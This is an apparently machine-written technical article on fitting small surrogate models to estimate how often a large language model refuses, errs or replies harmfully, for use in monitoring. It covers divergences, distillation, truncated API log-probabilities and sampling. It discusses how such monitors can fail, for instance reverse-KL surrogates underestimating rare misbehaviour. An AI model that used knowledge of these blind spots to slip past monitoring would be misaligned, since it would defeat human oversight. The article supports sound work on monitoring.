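# Small models fitted to approximate a large model's output distribution for monitoring

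## What is approximated, and what "variational" means here

In the monitoring of large language models, a surrogate is a small model fitted to approximate the output probabilities of a larger model, called the target. The target defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and each run draws one answer from it. To learn how the target behaves on that prompt, one must either draw many answers or find a way to estimate the same probabilities with less computation, which is what the surrogate is meant to provide.

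An operator may want to know, for every incoming prompt, how likely a large model is to refuse, err or misbehave. Running the model once per prompt gives a poor estimate of this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most probable token at every step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. This took over three million answers per model. Even far fewer are too many for a live service. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 32 answers per prompt to measure how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, and they say this kind of sampling takes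 too much computation where replies must come quickly.

Write x for a prompt and y for an output. The target gives each output a probability p(y|x), and the surrogate gives it q(y|x). Prompts arrive with frequencies of their own, the prompt distribution. An event is a yes/no property of an output, such as a refusal or a wrong tool call, and a function h(x, y) marks it with 1 or 0. The operator wants

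P(event | x) = Σ_y p(y|x) h(x, y),

the total probability of all outputs that have the property. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same expression, a sum over every possible continuation of the prompt. Nobody can carry out that sum for texts of realistic length, so the operator has to sample or approximate.

The surrogate's fidelity is how close q is to p over a given distribution of prompts. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes an experiment in which seventeen language-model agents repeatedly chose whether to retard, stay or advance, for a total of 1,700 model calls over 100 steps. The researchers fitted a surrogate to the measured frequencies of the three actions and tested it on held-out situations. They also froze the surrogate and substituted it for the language model in new group runs. In one condition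 of these runs, the surrogate correctly predicted "stay" in symmetric situations but also predicted it in collective situations where the language model did not stay.

### The monitored model and the judge

A keyword rule may be enough to compute h for refusals, but for harm or error, another language model, called a judge, usually computes it. Angell and colleagues use separate notation for the model that generates outputs and the judge that grades each one on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They count an output as harmful if it scores 0.75 or higher.

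Either the monitored model or the judge may be the one that takes more compute to run, so either may be the target. A surrogate of the monitored model needs only the prompt, so it can give an estimate before the model has written anything. A surrogate of the judge also needs the finished output, so x stands for the prompt and output together, y is the verdict, and p(y|x) is the judge's distribution over verdicts. A perfect copy of a judge reproduces the judge's mistakes and cannot predict what the monitored model will write next. One can also fit a small model directly to the event probability, which combines the effects of the monitored model and the judge in a single number. If that number is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the error lies in the surrogate's estimate of how the model behaves or of how the judge grades.

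### What "variational" means

A variational method replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the nearest member of a simpler family. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe the procedure: posit a family of densities, then use optimisation to find the member closest to the target. For a surrogate that must serve many prompts, the problem reads

q* = the q in Q that minimises the average over prompts of D(p(·|x), q(·|x)),

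where Q is the set of distributions that a small network of the chosen design can produce, and D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The restriction to Q buys the low cost and also sets a floor under the error, since even the nearest member may lie some way off. Once q* is in hand, averages under it take the place of averages under the target, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) sets out for any function of the outcome. With the event marker h as that function, the average is the operator's event probability.

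Most textbooks teach the idea through variational Bayes, where the difficulty is of another kind. There the hard distribution is a posterior p(z|x), the probability of unobserved quantities z given observed data x. Bayes' rule makes it p(z, x)/p(x). A statistician can usually compute the numerator for any given z, but p(x) is an integral over all z and often out of reach. The posterior is therefore available only up to an unknown constant. Blei and colleagues derive the standard way round this:

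log p(x) = KL(q(z)||p(z|x)) + ELBO(q), with ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(z, x)] − E_q[log q(z)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined below, and E_q is an average over draws from q. Since log p(x) is fixed, raising the second term lowers the first. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", where "evidence" is the traditional name for p(x), the density of the observed data. An ELBO value alone does not measure how close the fit is, because the divergence is the gap between the ELBO and log p(x), and log p(x) is unknown.

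When the target is a language model, the normalizing constant is not a problem, because the model's probabilities already sum to one. Anyone who can run the model can draw exact samples from it; the difficulty is the compute each sample takes. Someone fitting a surrogate can therefore average the divergence over the target's own distribution by sampling from it, an option mostly unavailable in Bayesian inference. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) points out that averaging over the posterior would require knowing it, so variational Bayes averages over q. *Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum* (2023) notes that averaging over the posterior instead leads to a separate method, expectation propagation.

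Fitting a surrogate is variational inference in the broad sense that Blei and colleagues attribute to Wainwright and Jordan, which covers any procedure that approximates a density by optimisation, whether or not the user is a Bayesian. In research on text generation, "variational" usually implies a model with a hidden variable, which a surrogate doesn't need. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (Shen, 2022), for example, uses variational inference to train models that first draw a hidden variable, representing something like topic or style, and then generate text conditional on it.

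### Entropy, divergence and total variation

Suppose that on one prompt the target errs with probability 0.10, and the surrogate gives that event 0.01.

The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), measures how spread out it is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The target's entropy here is 0.325 nats and the surrogate's is 0.056, so an operator who used the surrogate's entropy would think the target far more concentrated than it is.

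Forward KL averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over the target's outputs:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] = 0.9 log(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 log(0.10/0.01) = 0.144 nats.

Reverse KL exchanges the roles and averages over the surrogate's outputs:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x)/p(y|x)] = 0.99 log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.10) = 0.071 nats.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, which equals half of Σ |p(y|x) − q(y|x)|. Here it is 0.09. Some papers, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), leave out the half, which would give 0.18 for the same pair.

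The three measures part company as the surrogate's error changes. In each column below the target still errs with probability 0.10.

| | Surrogate gives 0.19 | Surrogate gives 0.01 | Surrogate gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.031 | 0.144 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Forward KL is infinite when the surrogate gives zero probability to an output the target can produce, and reverse KL is infinite when the surrogate can produce an output the target never would. Total variation barely changes when the probability of a rare output drops to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL guarantees a small total variation. The converse does not hold. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (Sason, 2015) notes that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation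 and still have an arbitrarily large KL. For example, if a target misbehaves once in a million outputs and the surrogate gives that behaviour probability zero, the forward KL is infinite, but the total variation can be as small as one in a million.

### Four outcome spaces

The designer of the surrogate chooses its outcome space, the set of possible outputs y to which it assigns probabilities. The same target has a different distribution over each outcome space.

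The finest level of approximation is the next token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. *UniCog* (2026) compares a surrogate with Qwen3-8B, a model about sixteen times its size, by the KL divergence between their token distributions. The next level is the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens, so token-level divergences add up along the text. An average forward KL of 0.01 nats per token, measured on text the target model generates, adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

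Many different texts can have the same meaning, which is a reason to model the distribution over meanings instead of texts. Phillips and colleagues pass each sampled answer through an embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. They fit a student network to predict where the target's answers will fall in that space. These students have between roughly 600,000 and 10 million parameters, against 3 to 8 billion for the targets. The students predict a density over meanings but cannot generate text. The coarsest space has only two points, event and no event, so the surrogate outputs a single probability.

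Mapping two distributions to a coarser space cannot increase the divergence between them. *The aBc Problem and Equator Sampling Renyi Divergences* (2019) states this result, the data-processing inequality, for partitions, where outcomes are sorted into bins and the divergence between the bin probabilities is at most the divergence between the original distributions. For example, a target model might choose among four texts, two refusals with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10 and two answers with probabilities 0.45 and 0.15, while the surrogate swaps the probabilities within each pair, giving the refusals 0.10 and 0.30 and the answers 0.15 and 0.45. The surrogate fits the distribution over texts badly, with a forward KL of 0.55 nats and a total variation of 0.50. But both models refuse with probability 0.40, so every divergence between their distributions over refusing and answering is zero.

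A surrogate can thus be useless for predicting text yet give the exact probability of one event, but that accuracy does not carry over to other events. van Erven and Harremoës prove that the full divergence is the supremum of the divergences over all finite partitions, so whenever two models differ over texts, some way of sorting the texts into bins exposes almost all of the difference. In the example, the event "uses the first wording" exposes all of it, with probability 0.75 under the target and 0.25 under the surrogate.

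A small KL divergence between the target's and the surrogate's distributions over text limits the error in any event's probability, but this guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the target misbehaves once in a thousand outputs, the surrogate's estimate is one in a million, and the two distributions otherwise match. The forward KL is about 0.006 nats, which looks like an excellent fit. By Pinsker's inequality, no event probability is off by more than about 0.054. That bound is correct, but it is so much larger than the true rate of 0.001 that it allows the surrogate's estimate to be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

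### Access to the target

What an operator can fit depends on what the target's provider gives access to. An operator who has the weights can use everything, including the network's internal activations. The student models of Phillips and colleagues need this access because their input is the target's internal state at the last token of the prompt. With such a surrogate, the target doesn't have to generate answers, but it still has to process every prompt.

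Access to full probabilities without the weights would be enough for most purposes, but interfaces differ in which probabilities they return. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) distinguishes interfaces that return probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated from those that also score text the user supplies ("prefill" or "echo" access). Reverse KL needs the second kind because it uses the target's probability for texts that the surrogate wrote. So do importance weights, the ratios p(y|x)/q(y|x) that reweight outputs drawn from q to represent the target.

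Most commercial interfaces that return probabilities return only those of the k most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities, for the top 5 to 20 tokens. The values varied between identical requests, so a surrogate fitted to one reading is fitted partly to noise. A survey of interfaces in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a limit of 20 tokens for Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and hosted GLM models. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much uncertainty this truncation leaves. If the returned values are true log-probabilities, the hidden tokens share the remaining probability, and the largest total variation between any two target distributions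 consistent with the reading equals that remainder. When the visible tokens sum to 0.97, the remainder is 0.03. If the interface returns only relative scores, the size of the remainder is unknown.

Often the large model returns only text, without probabilities. One can then estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly and counting, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this loses the efficiency of reading them in one pass. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses up to 16 samples per prefix, which is enough there because the test needs only a roughly correct ranking of the probabilities. With 16 samples, an estimated frequency cannot fall between zero and one sixteenth. Counting also finds alternatives slowly when a model repeats itself. For example, Zhao and colleagues found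 that two closed frontier models gave the identical tool call in 94 to 96% of resamples. People have still built surrogates with very limited access. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites work by Sanyal and colleagues, who trained a surrogate classifier using only the target's predicted class for each input.

### Fidelity, accuracy and calibration

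In a hypothetical set of two-option factual questions, half are easy and half are hard. The target picks the wrong option with probability 0.1 on each easy question and 0.7 on each hard one.

A surrogate that reproduces these probabilities exactly has perfect fidelity. It is also calibrated to the target, because the target errs on 70% of the questions where the surrogate puts the chance of error at 0.7. Its accuracy is poor because it favours the wrong option on every hard question. It is also not calibrated to correctness, since 70% of the answers given with confidence 0.7 would have to be right, and in this set all of them are wrong. A faithful surrogate should copy the target's misplaced confidence, as this one does.

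A small model that always gives the correct answer approximates the target very badly, because it gives the wrong option probability zero on questions where the target chooses it seven times in ten. A third model puts the chance of error at 0.4 on every question. The target errs on 40% of the whole set, so this model too is calibrated to the target and would report the overall error rate correctly, but the operator could not use it to identify the questions on which the target is most likely to err. To find out which kind of surrogate they have, operators need an audit sample, a set of randomly chosen cases on which someone runs the target or a trusted judge.

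Published results do not always measure how closely a surrogate matches its target. Phillips and colleagues fit their students to the target's sampled answers but evaluate them largely on predicting errors, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. On the TriviaQA questions, the students average 0.708, compared with 0.699 for the scatter of the 32 sampled answers they learned from. This difference is well within the spread between models. Even a clear difference would not establish how closely the students match the target, because a student could score higher by smoothing out sampling noise or by detecting signs of difficulty that the target's answers do not show.

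The relevant work goes by several names, and "variational surrogate" is not the name of an established method. Engineers have long called any fitted input-output mapping a surrogate, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) stresses that such a mapping, learned from finite data, needs its own error estimate. Machine-learning researchers call it distillation when a small model learns from a large one's outputs, probing when it learns from internal activations, and model extraction when the large model's owner has not consented. Other papers use an off-the-shelf smaller model as the surrogate. In *CELEUS* (2026), Llama-3-8B supplies auxiliary scores for Llama-3-70B without any fitting, and *SCORE* (2026) uses a lightweight open model to compute the likelihood of a given answer because the original model's probabilities are unavailable.

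Zhao and colleagues' auditor is also not fitted to the model it watches. It uses its own log-probabilities to score another model's tool calls and code, and is tested on whether correct actions get higher scores. On 139 hard coding solutions, a large open-weight scorer reached an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the audited model's own stated confidence. Such an auditor is useful where it disagrees with the model it watches, whereas a faithful copy would disagree as little as possible. Its score is evidence about whether a particular call is right, and it was not fitted to estimate how often the target would make that call.

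## Fitting the surrogate to the target's probabilities

An operator who can read the target's probabilities can fit the surrogate to them directly. The operator runs the target on a set of prompts, records its probabilities, trains the surrogate to minimise a divergence from them, and checks the fit on held-out prompts. This is a form of distillation, in which the target is called the teacher and the surrogate the student. Most distillation research aims for a small model that performs well, so its results may not carry over when the aim is to match the target closely.

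The prompts should come from the traffic the surrogate will monitor, because the loss is an average over prompts and a small model tends to fit the common ones best. The operator should also record the probabilities under the live service's settings. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Many services first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. An option that has probability 0.10 against a single alternative at temperature 1 has probability 0.04 at temperature 0.7. If the service runs at 0.7, a surrogate fitted at temperature 1 would overstate the option's probability more than twofold.

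If the target is a judge that replies with one word, a single pass over the input gives the probability that it answers "harmful". The same is true when the first token determines which tool the target calls. A refusal or a harmful passage usually spans many tokens, and in that case a single pass doesn't give its probability. The operator must either fit the surrogate token by token or estimate the event's frequency from sampled outputs.

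Token-level records take up a lot of space. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) puts the full distribution at about 129 kilobytes per position for a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, or about 260 petabytes for the web corpus used in training. A monitoring set is much smaller. At the same rate, 100,000 replies of 300 tokens each need about 4 terabytes. Computing the probabilities often takes more work than training on them. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs 2N arithmetic operations to process a token and three times as many to train on it. A target with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 billion operations to process a token, while a surrogate with half a billion parameters needs 3 billion to train on it. However, the operator has to run the target on the monitoring set only once and can reuse the records for surrogates of several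 sizes.

### Forward KL and soft labels

A soft label is the target's whole distribution over outcomes, where a hard label names a single outcome. Fitting to soft labels means minimising the cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x), and this is the same as minimising forward KL:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x) − Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p, q) − H(p).

The target's entropy H(p) does not depend on the surrogate, so it does not affect the optimisation. But cross-entropy can never fall below H(p), so a high loss may mean only that the target is unpredictable. If the operator has stored the target's soft labels, they can compute H(p) and subtract it from the loss.

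For whole texts, forward KL splits into a sum over positions:

KL(p||q) = E_{y∼p} Σ_t KL(p(·|x, y_<t) || q(·|x, y_<t)),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The outer average runs over texts that the target wrote. Many distillation experiments use web pages instead, which is cheaper, but they then fit the target's predictions in contexts that its own replies may seldom reach. A surrogate for monitoring should learn from replies by the target.

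Some standard options in distillation also change what the surrogate approximates. Trainers often divide both models' logits by a distillation temperature, which is separate from the temperature of the live service. Busbridge and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1, where the labels keep the teacher's own probabilities. Trainers may also base part of the loss on the token that comes next in the text. This pulls the surrogate towards human writing if a person wrote the text, but it doesn't change the optimum if the target wrote it, because the next token is then a draw from p.

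Training the teacher further on the student's corpus before distillation can also improve the student, but an operator can't do this because the retrained teacher is no longer the model in service. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher lowered a small student's loss on held-out text only from 2.99 to 2.98 nats. With the retrained teacher, the loss fell to 2.96.

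### Reverse KL and on-policy distillation

Written out in the same way, reverse KL is

KL(q||p) = −E_{y∼q}[log p(y|x)] − H(q).

Both terms depend on the surrogate, so neither can be dropped. The first term is an average over texts that the surrogate generates, and computing it requires the target's probability for each one. In a typical training step, the surrogate generates a reply, both models compute their next-token distributions at every position, and the trainer adds up the divergences and updates the surrogate. The updated surrogate generates different replies, so the target has to score new text throughout training. This takes more computation than training on stored labels, and it requires prefill or echo access to the target.

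Researchers call training on the student's own text on-policy distillation. Two 2023 papers introduced these methods for large language models. MiniLLM (Gu et al.) uses reverse KL, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al.) presents the method usually called GKD. The choice of which model writes the text is separate from the direction of the divergence, so a trainer can also minimise forward KL at each position of text that the surrogate wrote. For a single yes/no event, the surrogate writes no text, and the operator can compute either divergence from the recorded probability.

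### Two prompts the surrogate cannot tell apart

The choice of divergence matters because a small surrogate can't match the target exactly. If it could, both divergences would reach zero for the same surrogate. Suppose two prompts arrive equally often, and the target refuses one with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.50, for a true average refusal rate of 0.255. The surrogate is too small to tell the prompts apart, so it gives both the same refusal probability r.

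Under forward KL, the part of the average loss that depends on r is

−0.255 log r − 0.745 log(1 − r),

since the two soft labels average to 0.255 for refusing and 0.745 for answering. The derivative is zero at r = 0.255, the arithmetic mean.

Under reverse KL, the derivative of the average loss is

log[r/(1 − r)] − ½ (log[0.01/0.99] + log[0.50/0.50]).

It is zero when the log-odds of r equal the mean of the two prompts' log-odds, which is (−4.595 + 0)/2 = −2.298. That gives r = 0.091. One reaches the same number by taking the geometric mean of the refusal probabilities, √(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.071, and of the answer probabilities, √(0.99 × 0.50) = 0.704, and rescaling the pair to sum to one. Each solution does best on its own measure:

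| | r = 0.255 | r = 0.0913 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forward KL | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| Average reverse KL | 0.370 | 0.256 |

Across 10,000 such prompts, the target refuses about 2,550 times. The surrogate fitted with forward KL predicts the same number, while the one fitted with reverse KL predicts 913, just over a third as many. The shortfall grows as the prompts' refusal probabilities become more different. If the target refuses the first prompt with probability 0.0001, the true average is 0.25, but reverse KL gives 0.0099, about 1/25 of that. If the target never refuses the first prompt, reverse KL gives zero, because any positive r would make the divergence infinite.

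An operator who wants to know how often something happens should therefore fit with forward KL. The result also holds for more than two prompts. The derivative of the forward loss with respect to a logit is q − p, the surrogate's probability minus the target's. If the surrogate's last layer has a freely trainable bias term, these differences sum to zero over the training prompts at the minimum, so the surrogate's average event probability on those prompts equals the target's, no matter how many distinctions the surrogate misses.

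The surrogate's average is correct for the mix of prompts in the training set. But if the second prompt makes up only a tenth of live traffic, the true average is 0.059, while the surrogate's estimate is still 0.255. That estimate is also wrong for each prompt individually, at about 25 times the true value for one and about half the true value for the other. The raw loss would not show the problem clearly, because the cross-entropy of 0.568 nats combines 0.375 nats of the target's own entropy with 0.193 nats of misfit.

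### The case for reverse KL

Reverse KL is more useful when the surrogate has to generate text. Forward KL penalises the surrogate heavily for missing outputs the target produces, but comparatively little for spreading probability over outputs the target would never produce. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both and puts substantial probability on the empty region between them. In language, that region corresponds to garbled and half-corrupted sentences. Ji and colleagues trace the effect to the gradient, which scales with 1/q, where q is the probability the model gives to a training text. A text with almost no probability under the model therefore causes a very large update, whether or not it is worth learning.

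Their remedy is to minimise an approximation to total variation. Reverse KL addresses the same fault differently: it penalises the surrogate for writing text to which the target gives low probability. The surrogate then tends to concentrate on the target behaviour it can reproduce well, and its text is more fluent and less often implausible. On-policy training also trains it to continue from its own early mistakes, which the target's replies do not contain. An operator who wants realistic sample transcripts may prefer such a surrogate. It is risky for estimating rates, because the behaviour it leaves out may be the misbehaviour the operator is watching for.

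Direct comparisons on next-token prediction favour forward KL. With a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student, Busbridge and colleagues report a loss of 2.42 nats for forward KL and 2.70 for reverse KL. Anshumann and colleagues found a wider gap with 300-million-parameter students, 2.75 against 3.37, and reverse KL did worse than no distillation (2.81). Both groups measured loss on ordinary text, which penalises omissions and so favours forward KL, and neither trained the student on text it had generated itself. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well reverse KL works in the on-policy setting for which MiniLLM used it. Anshumann and colleagues also cite earlier studies that support each choice.

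*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence in that setting when one model is both teacher and student and the teacher copy sees extra material, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer and then states its confidence as a number, and training minimises reverse KL over both. Given the solution, the teacher copy puts nearly all its probability on a confidence close to 1, and the student learns to state the same figure without seeing the solution. Training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tool-use tasks with one of these methods raised its mean stated confidence from 0.971 to 0.996. The chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085.

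Zhang and colleagues write that such training widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but in their table the gap narrows in all eight comparisons because accuracy rose more than confidence. On science questions, the method raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The ability to separate right from wrong answers did not always decline; for Olmo-3-7B, it improved on tool use from 0.351 to 0.503. The models in the study also have no larger target to copy, and the study measures their stated confidence in their own answers rather than the probability that a surrogate gives to a target's behaviour.

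Their argument about unequal information also applies to surrogates. They prove that if the teacher's extra material is relevant to whether an answer is correct, no function of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best prediction, in squared error, is the average of that chance over the material the teacher might have seen. A surrogate has the same limitation when it doesn't receive the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the tool results that the target receives. However many parameters it has, it can't distinguish two inputs that differ only in the missing part, as in the two-prompt example. Forward KL then gives the arithmetic average of the target's probabilities over the missing part, and reverse KL gives the lower, geometric average. Where possible, the operator should give the surrogate the same context as the target.

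### Labels cut to the top k tokens

Suppose an interface shows only the top k tokens, and these hold 0.95 of the probability. The usual treatment is to divide each visible probability by 0.95, so that they sum to one, and set all the others to zero. A token with a true probability of 0.60 then rises to 0.632, or about 5% too high. If the token that would begin a refusal has a probability of 0.01 and falls outside the list, the labels give it a probability of zero.

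The effect compounds over long texts. If the visible tokens hold 0.95 of the probability at each of 300 positions, the chance that the target generates a reply entirely in visible tokens is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. Labels that cover only the visible tokens therefore give probability zero to nearly every reply of that length that the target generates. When the visible share is 0.999, as it may be if the target puts most of its probability on a few tokens, the chance is 74%, so the operator should check the visible share before deciding whether truncation is a problem.

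Leaving the visible values unscaled does not remove the bias. Anshumann and colleagues derive the gradient for this case. With a visible share of 0.95, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of a visible token i is 0.95 q_i − p_i, which is zero at q_i = p_i/0.95. The surrogate's probabilities must sum to one, and putting probability on hidden tokens does not lower the loss, so training produces the same inflated values.

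The damage is largest at the small k that interfaces offer. In the same study, 300-million-parameter students trained on fewer than 25 top tokens predicted text worse than students trained without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues kept 128 tokens and still did 0.11 nats worse than with the full distribution. They recovered nearly all of that difference by basing 30% of the training loss on the actual next token, which restores some of the tail. More training data does not remove the bias. When they kept only the most likely token, their students were overconfident about the text and became more so with further training.

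An operator using such an interface can pool the hidden tokens into one outcome, which Anshumann and colleagues call a ghost token. The target's ghost probability is 1 minus the visible tokens' total, here 0.05, and the surrogate's is the total it assigns to the same hidden tokens. The visible tokens then receive exactly the gradient they would get from the full distribution. With 50 visible tokens, this lowered the student's loss from 2.80 to 2.77 nats, compared with 2.75 for training on the full distribution. The remaining difference is plausible because the pooled label gives the hidden tokens' total probability but not which of them are likely. The method does not work with interfaces that return only relative scores.

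Operators who can see the whole distribution but do not want to store it can sample from it. At each position, Anshumann and colleagues draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and use the observed frequencies as the label. A single label approximates the distribution more crudely than a top-k list does, but it is unbiased because its average over many draws equals the teacher's distribution, including the tail. With 50 draws, a token of probability 0.001 appears in about 5% of labels, usually with a frequency of 0.02, which averages out to 0.001. Labels with 12 distinct sampled tokens produced a gradient 4 degrees away from that of the full distribution, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300.

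Calibration improved as well. Anshumann and colleagues report expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between the confidence in each group and the share that proved correct. For 3-billion-parameter students of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the results were:

| Labels | Calibration error | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12 tokens | 4.7% | 2.50 |
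| Top 50 tokens | 1.8% | 2.40 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 0.2% | 2.35 |
| Full distribution | 0.2% | 2.34 |

"Correct" here means that the student's most likely token was the one that came next in the text. Calibration measured this way reflects the student's fidelity to the teacher only because the teachers in the study were themselves well calibrated. Anshumann and colleagues note that training a base model to be an assistant can spoil its calibration, and a faithful surrogate would copy that error.

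### Size, data and the capacity gap

With unbiased labels, the surrogate's size and the amount of training data limit the fit. The largest controlled study of this is by Busbridge and colleagues, who trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs that predicts a student's loss on ordinary text to within about 1%. In outline it reads

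student loss = teacher loss + c × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in distillation, and A, B and the exponents are positive constants. The factor c depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach without a teacher. As D grows, the second fraction vanishes and the first remains, so extra data cannot make up entirely for a student that is too small.

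Improving the teacher past a certain point raises the student's loss, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case. In their data, a teacher's size and training affect the student only through the loss the teacher reaches, and the gap depends on how well each model can learn, which depends partly on its size.

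Someone who wants a good small model can respond by choosing a weaker teacher, but an operator has to copy the model in service. The KL divergence between teacher and student increased with the teacher's capability in every series of runs, so upgrading the target can make a surrogate of the same size less faithful even after complete retraining. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that students with 198 million parameters had not properly learned low-probability outcomes, which include many of the events an operator cares about. Raising the training data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens brought these students' confidence closer to their teachers' at every teacher size.

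These experiments concern next-token prediction on web text, with teachers much smaller than the largest models now in use. They do not show how large a surrogate must be to predict one yes/no event. The required size may be far smaller, because a single probability per prompt is much simpler to learn than a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens. An operator can find it by training surrogates of several sizes on the same stored labels and comparing their forward KL on held-out prompts. If the divergence still falls from one size to the next, the smaller model was missing distinctions that the larger one captures. If it levels off well above zero, the labels may be noisy or the surrogate may lack information that the target had, and more parameters will not fix either problem.

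## Fitting the surrogate to sampled outputs

When an interface returns only text, the operator has to fit the surrogate to sampled answers. Sampling is also the usual method when the outcome of interest is the meaning of an answer, or an event that spans many tokens. The operator draws S answers from the target for each of N prompts, maps each answer to a point in the chosen outcome space, and minimises

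loss = −(1/NS) Σ_i Σ_s log q(y_is|x_i),

where y_is is the s-th answer to prompt i. This is maximum likelihood: it selects the surrogate under which the sampled answers are most probable. Each answer is a draw from p, so for any given surrogate the expected loss is the same cross-entropy H(p, q) as with soft labels. Maximum likelihood on samples is therefore forward KL with sampling noise. The earlier results carry over, with the sampled frequencies in place of the true probabilities.

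The sampling noise on any one prompt is large. If the target refuses with probability 0.10, then 32 answers contain 3.2 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and about 3% of such prompts show no refusals at all. A surrogate flexible enough to memorise each prompt's frequency would reproduce this noise and assign zero probability to refusal on some prompts. A smaller or more strongly regularised surrogate has to give similar prompts similar probabilities, which averages out the noise. The operator can detect memorising by tracking the loss on answers to held-out prompts.

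The operator can't determine the target's entropy over whole answers from text alone, so they can't subtract it from the loss to get the forward KL divergence. But the entropy is the same for every surrogate, so if one surrogate's loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's on the same held-out answers, its forward KL is also about 0.05 nats lower.

### A density over meanings

Semantic Self-Distillation, the method of Phillips and colleagues, fits a distribution over what answers mean. For each of 4,000 training prompts, they draw 32 answers at temperature 1. An embedding model turns each answer into 128 numbers, and principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the answers vary most, reduces these to 16. The student network reads h, the target's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, taken from one layer. It outputs a mixture of K Gaussians, or bell curves, over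 the embedding e:

q(e|h) = Σ_k π_k(h) N(e; μ_k(h), σ_k²(h)).

The network uses h to compute each Gaussian's weight π_k, centre μ_k and spread σ_k in each dimension. Training maximises the average log-density at the 32 sampled embeddings. Phillips and colleagues tried values of K up to 10, reasoning that 32 answers were unlikely to contain more than ten distinct meanings.

The warning signal is the Rényi entropy of order 2,

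H₂ = −log ∫ q(e|h)² de.

With separate outcomes instead of a density, the integral becomes the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent answers agree. Ten equally likely meanings give 0.1, or 2.30 nats. For a Gaussian mixture the integral has an exact formula,

∫ q(e|h)² de = Σ_i Σ_j π_i π_j N(μ_i; μ_j, σ_i² + σ_j²),

so the student needs no sampling to compute it. Ordinary entropy has no such formula for mixtures. Squaring also shrinks the contribution of rare outcomes. If one meaning has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, H₂ is 0.020 nats, compared with 0.056 for ordinary entropy, so a high H₂ warns that answers are scattered and says little about an occasional bad one. Because a density can exceed one, H₂ can also be negative, and its main use is to rank prompts.

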